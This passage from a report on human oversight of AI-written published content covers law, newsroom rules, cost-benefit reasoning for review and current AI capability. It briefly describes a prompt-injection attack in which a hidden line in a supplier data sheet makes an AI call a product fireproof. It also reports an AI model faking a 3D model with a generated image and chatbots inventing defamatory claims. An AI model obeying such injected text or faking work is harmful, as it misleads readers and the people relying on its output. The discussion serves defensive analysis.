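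The other is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A product page for a raincoat involves no such decision. If the shop's AI refused a customer credit and wrote the letter explaining why, Article 22 could apply to the refusal, but it would not require a person to approve the letter's wording.

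### Who owns text that AI wrote

US copyright law depends on who created the expression, which is the particular words or images, not the facts and ideas behind them. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, that using AI as an aid doesn't prevent someone from owning their work. People can own the text they wrote themselves, their creative changes to AI output, and their creative selection and arrangement of it. But prompts alone don't give a person enough control over current systems to make them the author of the output, even if they revise the prompt many times.

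The courts have confirmed that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image and named his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because Thaler had claimed no human authorship, the case didn't settle how much a person must contribute.

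The mode of oversight doesn't fully determine what the human owns. Suppose a copywriter decides everything the raincoat page should say, gives the AI a list of facts and publishes the result unchanged. The work is agent-assisted, but the copywriter may own none of its sentences. An editor in the loop who thoroughly rewrites half of an AI draft could own the rewritten half. An editor who only approves a draft gains no ownership, and almost certainly neither does one who only changes "waterproof" to "showerproof".

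A competitor in the United States could therefore probably copy the shop's unedited AI pages without infringing copyright. This may matter little for a raincoat description, but it matters much more to a magazine or news agency that earns its income by licensing text.

### False statements about people

Liability for defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, depends less on who wrote the words than on who published them and how careful the publisher was. A Georgia court decided one of the first American cases about AI output, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. The journalist established that this was false and never published it.

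The court ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, would not have taken the reply as fact. It also found that Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages. A newspaper could not easily use the same defence, because it presents its articles as fact. If the journalist had printed the accusation, it would have been the newspaper's own statement, even if the article named ChatGPT as the source.

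How closely someone read the text can affect what a claimant can prove in a defamation case. In the United States, a private individual generally has to show at least negligence, while a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. If an editor reads a false claim about a senator, doubts it and approves it anyway, those doubts are evidence against the newspaper. If nobody read the claim, the senator's case may be harder to win because there are no such doubts to prove. A private individual could still argue that publishing accusations unread is careless. Courts have decided too few cases to show how they will treat unattended publishing, but it would be bad if the law rewarded publishers for not reading what they publish.

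In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI summary that wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Once someone has reported such an error, a publisher that leaves the text up will find it harder to argue that it had no reason to doubt the text's accuracy. A publisher with no human on the loop therefore still needs someone to read complaints promptly.

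### The Politico arbitration

Contracts can require more oversight than the law does. In 2024, journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified a union contract with a section on AI. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight.

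The dispute concerned two tools. Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate prominently on the homepage. Report-Builder generated 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to Politico's journalists. The union filed grievances in August 2024, and on 26 November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by introducing both tools without notice, bargaining or human oversight.

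According to the union, the arbitrator found that nobody had edited the summaries, which appeared outside the normal publishing system and contained factual errors that went uncorrected. The subscribers' reports also went out without editorial review. Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* adds that the arbitrator called some of their contents "erroneous and even absurd". Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief said they respected the decision, according to Press Gazette.

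Both tools were human-out-of-the-loop, which made the case fairly easy. It doesn't establish whether the contract required a journalist to approve each summary, or whether monitoring them with the power to veto would have been enough. The arbitrator also limited his criticism of AI's accuracy to the tools "as used in these instances", and AI models have improved a lot since 2024. But neither better accuracy nor an editor's approval would have excused the lack of notice.

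The ruling led to negotiations over the remedy. In May 2026, NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* announced that the company would close Report-Builder and not revive Live Summaries. The union had wanted the tools gone, but the contract didn't forbid them. Politico could have proposed versions that included an editor and bargained over them. The ruling binds only the parties to the contract, although other unions can ask for similar terms.

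### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's legislature considered a similar rule for every newsroom in the state, then dropped it. The original bill, set out in the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), required a human worker with the authority to approve, deny or modify AI-made news content to review it before publication. That would have made human-in-the-loop the legal minimum. The bill also protected news workers from losing their jobs to AI.

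The version that passed contains neither provision. The New York State Senate's amended text requires a conspicuous notice on news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI, unless the content is eligible for copyright registration. The state's attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

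New York's copyright exemption leads to different results from the European rule. If an editor checks every fact in an AI-written article and approves it without changing a word, a newspaper in the EU needs no label, provided it holds editorial responsibility. In New York it probably would need one, because the editor contributed no expression of their own. If a writer instead rewrote the AI's draft in their own words without checking any facts, the article would probably be exempt in New York but not in the EU. The EU rule is more useful to readers deciding whether to believe an article, because it indicates whether anyone checked the text rather than who wrote it. The New York text also does not make clear whether an article is exempt if a person wrote only part of it.

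Whittaker's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1. It does not appear to have become law yet. The record in FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* ends with the Assembly returning the bill to the Senate on 5 June 2026. On 1 October, the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) still opposed the bill as unworkable, constitutionally suspect and hardest on small news outlets.

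Large majorities may not protect the FAIR News Act from a veto. In November Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed another bill that had passed almost unanimously, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that their answers might be wrong. She objected that it also covered artistic and expressive content and might conflict with constitutional protections for free speech (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The FAIR News Act defines news media to include entertainment programming, so it is open to a similar objection.

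### What newsrooms require of themselves

Most journalists have neither Politico's contract nor a law that requires review, so they depend on their employers' own rules. These vary in how much they let AI do:

- The Associated Press's guidance of August 2023 was the strictest. A photo caption in Pluribus News recalls that it barred staff from using generative AI to create publishable content. Staff had to treat anything such a tool produced as unvetted source material, which allows agent-assisted work and little else.
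- *The Guardian*'s principles, from the same year, allow significant AI-generated elements if there is a specific benefit, human oversight and the explicit permission of a senior editor.
- The BBC's guidance of 2024 requires active editorial oversight and approval, to a degree that suits the use. This leaves room for lighter checks on subtitles, say, than on a news report.

The AP's rule covered generative AI but not the template software behind its unreviewed earnings reports, so the rule doesn't imply a general objection to unattended publishing.

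Publishers can revise such rules whenever they like. They can also enforce them against employees. The Ars Technica reporter who published invented quotations had broken the site's written policy, and he lost his job. But staff and readers usually have no way to hold the publisher to the rules. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, complains in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* that newsrooms don't have to follow their own guidelines and that "they're not enforceable". Critics of the New York bill argue that letting state officials police newsrooms would threaten their editorial independence, especially in states whose politicians are hostile to the press. Union contracts avoid that danger because journalists enforce them, but they protect readers only where readers' and journalists' interests coincide.

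### Whether a signature secures accountability

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gives a reason to doubt one argument for requiring approval, that it leaves somebody to answer for every item. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

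One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A light on the control panel went out when the system told a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut and made the accident worse. Much of the blame fell on them, although the panel had misled them.

An editor at the outdoor shop who has to clear 1,000 pages a day alone could easily end up in the same position. If a page about a camping stove leaves out a warning and somebody gets hurt, the records will show who pressed "approve" and when, but they may not show who set the quota or that the data sheet failed to load. Without those facts, nobody can judge whether the editor was morally responsible in Sterz and colleagues' sense. The shop should therefore record the editor's workload and which documents were on the screen,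 along with the editor's name.

Not everyone who takes the blame is in a crumple zone. The Ars Technica reporter's illness might reduce his blame, but nothing about the AI tool prevented him from checking the quotations. The test is whether the person had a fair chance to prevent the error, and pressing a button is weak evidence that they did.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between clear responsibility and explainable results. If one editor approves a finished page, it is easy to tell who let it through, but the approval doesn't show how the AI arrived at "waterproof". A long exchange between a copywriter and an AI may show where the word came from but leave it unclear whose mistake it was. Chiodo and colleagues also warn that laws focused on simple arrangements can turn the person at the end of the process into a scapegoat.

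The trade-off exists if responsibility means having caused the error, but the law often assigns responsibility without deciding who caused it. A newspaper is responsible for a mistake in an article whether a reporter, an editor or a piece of software made it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong advice about fares from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website. No employee had approved the advice, and the customer didn't have to show that one was at fault.

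The best reply to the worry about crumple zones is that the company can answer for the harm, rather than an individual employee. Somebody must answer to the person who was harmed, and an AI system can't pay compensation or be ashamed. The AI Act places the duty to label AI content on the organisation that uses the AI, and the European Commission doesn't treat employees who follow the organisation's instructions as separately responsible under Article 50. Editorial responsibility can also rest with a publishing company. The guidelines recommend publishing contact details for whoever holds it, so that readers know where to complain.

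Holding the company responsible also puts pressure on the party that can hire more editors or lower the quota. An editor who fears punishment may read more carefully but can't make those changes. Individual discipline still makes sense for an editor who had the time and evidence to check a page but approved it without looking. In defamation cases, people who took part in publishing a statement may also be sued personally, so an editor has good reason to ask for enough time before agreeing to sign.

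The legal consequences of each mode for text are roughly as follows. The New York column applies only if the bill becomes law. Every publisher remains answerable for what it publishes.

| Mode | EU label on public-interest text | New York label on news | US copyright | Evidence of fault if the text defames someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted | Not needed if someone checks the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility | Usually not needed | Covers the person's own wording and creative arrangement | What the writer knew and checked |
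| Human-in-the-loop | The same, but routine approval is not enough | Needed unless the editor's changes make the text eligible for copyright | Covers only the editor's creative changes | What the approver knew, doubted or failed to check |
| Human-on-the-loop | Needed unless someone reviews the text before it goes live | Usually needed | Usually none | Warnings that the editor ignored or answered too slowly |
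| Human-out-of-the-loop | Needed | Needed | None | The decision to publish unread, and complaints left unanswered |

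## When fully autonomous publication is defensible

The law seldom stops a publisher from putting out text that nobody has read, so the decision to leave people out is mostly the publisher's own. A good case for that decision needs seven premises:

1. One bad item can do only a little harm.
2. Somebody can find and undo errors before they do much harm.
3. The publisher has measured the error rate on this particular task, and it is low.
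4. Errors don't fall mainly on certain people or repeat across many items.
5. Readers have a true idea of how the publisher made the item.
6. Someone answers for it.
7. Human review would cost more than it saves.

Some of these can make up for one another. For example, the outdoor shop can tolerate more errors about socks than about camping stoves. But nothing makes up for a lack of honesty or accountability, so the expense of checking a page doesn't make it more acceptable for that page to deceive its readers.

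### How much harm one page can do

Even a product description can do harm, because the AI decides what it says. If the AI adds that a child's sleeping bag is suitable for newborns, the shop has published safety advice. The harm one bad item can do therefore depends on the worst thing the AI might plausibly write, and the shop has to limit that. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends building such limits into the software instead of relying on instructions to the model, especially for riskier actions. The shop's publishing system could, for example, hold any page that mentions infants or naked flames.

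Somebody also has to find an error before anyone can undo it. If a shop's page wrongly describes a raincoat as waterproof, customers will send the coat back and the shop will soon learn of the mistake. If the same page gives the wrong year for the invention of waterproof cloth, few readers will have reason to doubt it, and the error may stay up for years. A lack of complaints is good evidence only about errors that readers would notice and bother to report.

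Published content is also harder to undo than many other things an agent does. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It lists "sending communications", along with permanently deleting data and making payments, as irreversible actions that should need human approval. Taken literally, that goes too far, because a person would have to approve every notice that a parcel has left the warehouse. But correcting a page doesn't help people who have already acted on an error in it, so this premise holds only if few people see an error before somebody finds it.

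### Measuring the errors and seeing where they fall

A model's general reputation can't replace an error rate measured on the task itself. Mitchell and colleagues argue that tests before launch can't cover every way an agent might fail, because developers design agents to work without step-by-step instructions. They add that thorough testing of multi-step agents costs more than most organisations can afford. This is a strong objection to an agent that picks its own topics, searches the web and posts what it finds, but a much weaker one to a system that turns one data sheet into one product page, since an editor could compare 300 pages with their data sheets in about two days. A publisher that wants to rely on a measured error rate therefore has a good reason to keep the AI's task narrow.

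The publisher must also decide what counts as an error. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that Anthropic's newest model still falls short of people in places, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations (invented facts). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a subtler fault from tests at their own research organisation, Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget, which limits how much text they can produce, too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. GPT-6 Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about the models, a mistake that a fact-checker could miss even after confirming the 22% figure.

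Even a correct average can hide a serious problem. If 10 of the shop's 1,000 pages are wrong, the error rate is 1%. But if all 10 are among the 50 pages in Finnish, one Finnish page in five is wrong, and Finnish customers get much worse service than everyone else. The shop would need to measure the error rate separately for each language and for any other group whose pages the AI might handle badly.

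Some harms appear only when many people receive the same content. Singapore's PDPC gives the example of a stock-recommendation algorithm that leads many investors to make similar trades, which makes the market more volatile. Checking each recommendation separately would not reveal this.

### Honesty and someone to complain to

A page with an AI label can comply with disclosure law and still mislead readers. If the page says "we wore this coat for a week in the Lake District", a note at the bottom about AI doesn't make it honest, because nobody wore the coat. The shop should ban its AI from claiming personal experience, whatever the law says about labels.

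Accountability requires that complaints reach someone who can correct the page, so a company name in small print is not enough. The agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer did not meet this requirement because its operator was anonymous.

### When review is worth its cost

A simple inequality shows whether it pays to have a person check an item before publication. Let *p* be the chance that the item contains an error, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* the loss that the error would cause if published, and *c* the cost of the review. The review prevents an average loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

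*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The shop's assumed figures are a 2% error rate and reviewers who catch 70% of errors. If a three-minute review costs $2 in editor time, review saves money when an error costs more than $2 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about $143.

Suppose that each returned raincoat costs the shop $15, and that five customers return theirs before somebody corrects the page. The loss is $75, and reviewing the page isn't worthwhile because it costs $2 and saves an average of only $1.05. For a bestseller with 50 returns, the loss is $750 and review saves an average of $10.50. The error may be the same on both pages, which suggests that the shop should choose pages for review partly by how many people will read them.

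A page that gives a medicine's dosage is very different. Suppose one wrong dosage page in ten leads to a serious injury, which we value at $1 million, so the average loss per wrong page is $100,000. A pharmacist's check costs $25. With a 2% error rate, the check saves an average of $1,400. Even if the AI makes only one error in 1,000 pages, the check still saves an average of $70.

The AI might one day be accurate enough to make the pharmacist's check a waste of money. Rearranging the inequality shows that review stops paying when the error rate falls below *c* / (*dL*). By the rule of three, a publisher needs about 3*dL* / *c* error-free pages to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low:

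| | Raincoat page | Dosage page |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one review | $2 | $25 |
| Loss from one error | $75 | $100,000 |
| Error rate below which review doesn't pay | 3.8% | 0.036% |
| Error-free pages needed to show it | 79 | 8,400 |

So the evidence needed to justify dropping review grows in proportion to the harm. The shop could collect 79 pages in a morning, but a health publisher might not have 8,400 dosage pages, and that figure assumes the checker recognises every error.

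A publisher can also misuse the inequality. If editors catch only 30% of errors, the loss per error at which review pays for itself rises from $143 to $333, but giving the editors the data sheet may be a better response than publishing without review. The inequality also compares human review only with doing nothing. If an automated check costing a fraction of a cent removes 80% of the errors first, the error rate falls to 0.4%, and human review pays for itself only when an error costs more than $714. This assumes that people still catch 70% of the remaining errors, which may be the hardest to spot.

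### One fault on 1,000 pages

The calculation so far assumes that errors on different pages are independent. Suppose instead that the shop builds 1,000 pages from one template, which has a 2% chance of being faulty and making every page wrong. Each page still has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the average number of wrong pages is still 20, but the shop will have either no wrong pages or 1,000.

Reading six pages is worthwhile for the shop, even though judging each page separately would lead it to read none, because review still saves only $1.05 for every $2 it costs. An editor who reads one page has a 70% chance of spotting a fault that would otherwise cost $75,000, and that first reading saves an average of $1,050. If each further page offers a fresh 70% chance of catching a fault missed so far, the second reading is worth $315, the sixth about $2.55, and the seventh less than it costs.

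The shop should therefore hold the batch until someone has read about six pages, and can then publish the other 994 unread. In practice, the chances of catching a fault on each page are not entirely independent, because an editor who lacks the data sheet will miss the same fault on every page. Reading six pages also doesn't address errors that affect only one page, but at these prices, reviewing every page to find them would cost more than it saves.

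The loss may also grow faster than the number of pages. Customer service can deal with five returned coats in an afternoon, but 5,000 returns could overwhelm it, and a regulator is more likely to investigate 1,000 false claims than one. Repeated faults are therefore the main danger in unattended publishing at scale, and a low error rate on earlier batches is only weak evidence that a new template is free of them.

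### Singapore's matrix

PDPC's 2020 framework proposes a less mathematical method. An organisation rates the probability and the severity of harm as high or low, which places the decision in one of four cells. The framework assigns no fixed mode to each cell, because severe harm means something very different in a clothing store than in a hospital.

In PDPC's example of an online shop that recommends food, low severity is enough to justify leaving people out of the loop, however likely a poor recommendation is. Under the inequality, small harms can still justify review if they are frequent. If 10% of items are wrong, reviewing each item for $2 saves money once an error costs more than about $29.

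The matrix handles rare but severe harm better than the inequality does. A one in ten chance of losing $100 and a one in 100,000 chance of losing $1 million both have an average loss of $10, so the inequality gives the same result for both, while the matrix puts them in opposite corners. Separating them seems right, partly because nobody is likely to check the 300,000 error-free items needed to show that the rarer risk is that rare. A large loss can also ruin the person who bears it, and savings on other items don't help that person.

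PDPC adds in a footnote that organisations may also consider the nature of the harm, whether people can reverse it or seek redress, and whether human involvement is feasible. It cites the ride-hailing company Grab, which assigns more than 5,000 trips a minute without human review. Feasibility is a weaker argument for publishers because most shops could publish fewer pages, while passengers need a driver at once.

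IMDA's framework for agents, which builds on the 2020 one, breaks the two ratings down into factors an organisation can check. The severity of a mistake depends on how much error the work can tolerate, what data and outside systems the agent can reach, and whether it can change things or only read them. The likelihood depends on how freely the agent plans its work, how complex the task is, and whether it handles material from untrusted sources. An agent that writes from the shop's own data sheets could therefore get different ratings from one that writes the same page from whatever it finds online.

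The framework includes an example from Dayos, which automates office software. Dayos scored each type of request to its IT help desk by severity, reversibility and whether human review was realistic. For 60% of requests, such as password resets, the AI acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the AI's proposed fix. For the remaining 10%, such as security changes, Dayos doesn't let the AI act at all, an option that is easy to forget when choosing a mode of oversight.

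Publishers should be careful about copying the first group. The person who asked for the new password confirms the AI's solution or objects to it, so someone who knows the right answer sees every result, but readers of a product page usually don't know what it should have said.

### How good unattended work is now

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) is the best-known measure of what AI can do alone. It consists of 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly for freelance clients, in fields such as design, video, audio, architecture and data analysis. An AI agent gets the original brief and files and does the whole project alone. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

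In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, the best result was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

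This is very fast progress, but clients would still reject more than half of the best model's work. The failure rate for the shop's pages could be lower, because the projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and most involve much more than text. Even in 2025, the few successes included report writing, advertising images and logos. Many of the failures couldn't occur on a product page, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

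The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking. It doesn't measure harm either. A client might reject a harmless animation because it is ugly, yet accept an attractive leaflet that gives one wrong dose. The judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each piece of work, which is hardly enough to check every fact in a long report.

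The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI could replace the human judges. Its automated judge passed 17.9% of the projects done by GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, while people accepted only 6.25%. For Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge ranked the models well but passed far too much of their work. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. The judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file to discover this, and it was unreliable at operating such software. Checking text against a data sheet is easier, but a shop that relies on an AI's verdict alone to estimate its error rate could also underestimate it.

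Epoch AI's tests are closer to content work. They covered 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October the best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test with six newer models, and none met the standard.

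However, Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A publisher might reasonably do the same, handing over a single narrow task once the AI meets the standard for it, regardless of the AI's average performance across all tasks.

In advertising, fully AI-made work can compete with people's. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) tested ads written for people with particular personality traits. Participants were shown four ads, two by AI and two by people, and the AI's ads got 51.14% of the clicks. The most popular ad, with about 32%, was by a person. But participants had to choose one of the four, and people scrolling past ads in real life can ignore all of them.

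The ads in Ju and Aral's experiment ran on a real social network, but a person had submitted every one, so the results don't show how fully AI-made ads would perform. Clicks are also a poor test of whether an ad is fit to publish without review, because an ad that falsely calls a raincoat waterproof might well get more clicks than an accurate one.

### What the calculation leaves out

The loss in the inequality should include everyone's losses, but the shop pays for only some of them. It pays for the returned coat, but the parent still makes a wasted trip and the child gets wet. Other websites may also copy the error, and the shop will never learn how much harm that does. A publisher that counts only its own losses will review too little, just as a factory that doesn't pay for the damage from its smoke will produce too much of it. Compensation and fines correct this only in part, because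 few people complain about a small loss.

Critics can also object that pages that each pass the test may do harm together. If a page costs almost nothing to make, publishing it can be worthwhile for the publisher even if hardly anyone finds it useful. But if 10,000 people each spend ten seconds discovering that a page is worthless, they lose almost 28 hours in total, and the publisher bears none of that loss. One could argue that a page not worth $2 of an editor's time isn't worth a reader's time either. This is a good rule for a shop that wants 50 near-identical articles about raincoats to attract search traffic, but a bad one for a help page in a language with few speakers, which might be very valuable to a handful of people.

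Hostile inputs are a more serious problem because the measured error rate doesn't account for them. A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's system, could hide a sentence in a data sheet that tells the AI to describe the product as fireproof. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and IMDA warns that access to untrusted outside data makes it more likely. The shop's tests on genuine data sheets would not have revealed the problem. An attacker could also put the same sentence in every data sheet and time the attack to do the shop the most harm. An editor who reads the finished page might notice the strange claim without knowing its source. If nobody reads the pages, the AI should work only from sources the shop trusts, and the software should block dangerous claims regardless of what the data sheet contains.

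Finally, staff lose skills gradually, and the price of a single page doesn't reflect that loss. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a point at which nobody left understands the work well enough to oversee it. The monthly audit would then continue, but the auditor would no longer know what a good page looks like. Having staff write some pages would help, but it would use up part of the money the shop saved.

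### What compulsory review costs

Requiring human approval for everything because of these objections would not necessarily make readers safer. Reviewers miss many errors, and marking a page as reviewed can make everyone else less careful. A manager might drop the automated checks because an editor has approved the page, while the editor approves it because the automated checks found no problems.

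Reviewing harmless items also takes time away from dangerous ones. An editor who reads all of the day's 1,000 pages has 29 seconds for each. Reading only the 100 about safety equipment would leave almost five minutes for each. *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, an Aalto University course text, similarly says that approving every low-risk output would often waste time. It recommends asking how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone can reverse it, whether the work needs expert judgment, and whether it affects someone's rights or safety.

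Delay can also do harm, because customers keep reading the wrong page while its correction waits for approval. But publishers may exaggerate this harm. In Digiday's *Despite the hype, agentic AI isn’t ready to take the brand*, a manager at the mortgage lender New American Funding says that content that used to take days to write, edit and clear with the legal department can be ready the same day with AI. People there still review most content before publication. Oura, which makes health-tracking devices, told Digiday that it published no AI-made content without human involvement. If writing was the slow part, a company can keep its reviewers and still publish much faster.

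Stenbom Swedling makes the broadest argument against compulsory review in *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?*, an essay for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford. The essay objects that newsrooms equate responsible AI with human oversight. It argues that oversight doesn't scale as systems become more complex and can't work for content that changes for each reader, so journalists take the blame for errors they can't control.

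Stenbom Swedling imagines two ways to cover company earnings. In one, agents collect the filings, write the articles and distribute them instantly, and journalists are there mainly to take responsibility if something goes wrong. In the other, agents still write basic reports but also flag unusual patterns for reporters, who decide what matters, interview people and investigate. Stenbom Swedling prefers the second because it uses people for what they do best.

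This is a good argument for moving people away from routine approval, but less clearly one for publishing the basic reports unread, because the essay doesn't explain who would catch a wrong profit figure. An automatic comparison with the filing could catch the error, probably better than a tired reporter would. Stenbom Swedling also warns against organising newsrooms around speed and scale, so a publisher can't cite the essay to justify simply dismissing its editors.

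### Five kinds of content

Whether the publisher is honest and answerable depends on the publisher more than on the type of content. The other premises give quite different results for weather reports, help pages, news, obituaries and health advice:

| Content | Is the harm from one bad item small? | Can someone find and undo errors in time? | Can the publisher measure the error rate? | Do errors avoid falling on particular people? | Does review cost more than it saves? | Suitable mode |
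|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine weather report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Human-out-of-the-loop |
| Translated help page | Usually | Usually | Yes, for each language | Only if every language passes | Usually | Human-out-of-the-loop, with exceptions |
| Breaking news | No | No | Hardly | No | No | Human-in-the-loop |
| Obituary | No | No | Only slowly | No | No | Agent-assisted or human-in-the-loop |
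| Health advice | Often no | Often no | Rarely well enough | No | No | Human-in-the-loop |

Local weather reports are the clearest case for publishing without human review. The AI turns a forecaster's figures into sentences, and software can check every temperature in the text against the original. A mistake might leave a reader caught in the rain, but it does little harm, and the next report soon replaces it. A service that covers thousands of towns every hour also couldn't have people read each report. Storm warnings are different because an error or a delay could lead to deaths. The service should automatically pass on the official warning word for word as soon as it is issued, and a person should watch the system during severe weather.

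An online shop can also defend publishing machine-translated help pages without checking each one, provided that a person has approved the original. If a page about changing a delivery address names the wrong button, the customer soon finds out. The alternative may be no page in that language, which is worse than a page with an occasional clumsy sentence. But staff who can't read Finnish won't notice bad Finnish pages, so the shop should pay a Finnish speaker to check a sample before launch and at intervals afterwards. It should also label each page as machine-translated and link to the original. Someone who reads the language should check every page about payments, deleting an account or using a stove safely before it is published.

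Almost none of these premises hold for breaking news. Early reports conflict, so errors are likely, and last month's error rate is a poor guide to an unprecedented event. A false accusation spreads within minutes and severely harms the person accused. Even when readers need news quickly, an editor can check a two-sentence alert in a minute or two and let the longer article wait. Election counts and sports scores are different because software can take them directly from an official source and check them against it.

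The worst errors in an obituary, such as announcing the death of someone who is alive or repeating a false allegation about someone who has just died, are rare, but they hurt a few people badly, and a correction doesn't undo the harm. Skipping human review also gains little, because newspapers publish few obituaries compared with weather reports and can prepare many of them in advance. At the usual error and detection rates, a $14 check pays for itself once an error costs more than $1,000, and most families would surely put the harm higher than that. Many readers would also assume that a person had thought about the life they were reading about.

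A pharmacist or doctor should approve every page of health advice that gives dosages, such as how much of a medicine to give a baby, and every later change to it, including translations. Advice on treating a blister is less dangerous, but a clinician should approve it too, because the AI might leave out the signs of infection. One check can serve thousands of readers, so the cost per reader is low.

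A health chatbot is a harder case because nobody can approve each reply before a parent reads it. Refusing to answer isn't always safe, since a parent asking at night may have no doctor to call. The publisher could have clinicians approve a set of answers in advance and let the AI choose only from those. If none fits, or if the parent describes an emergency, the chatbot should direct them to a person or an emergency number. The AI may still choose the wrong answer, so clinicians would need to test its choices on realistic questions before the service opens.
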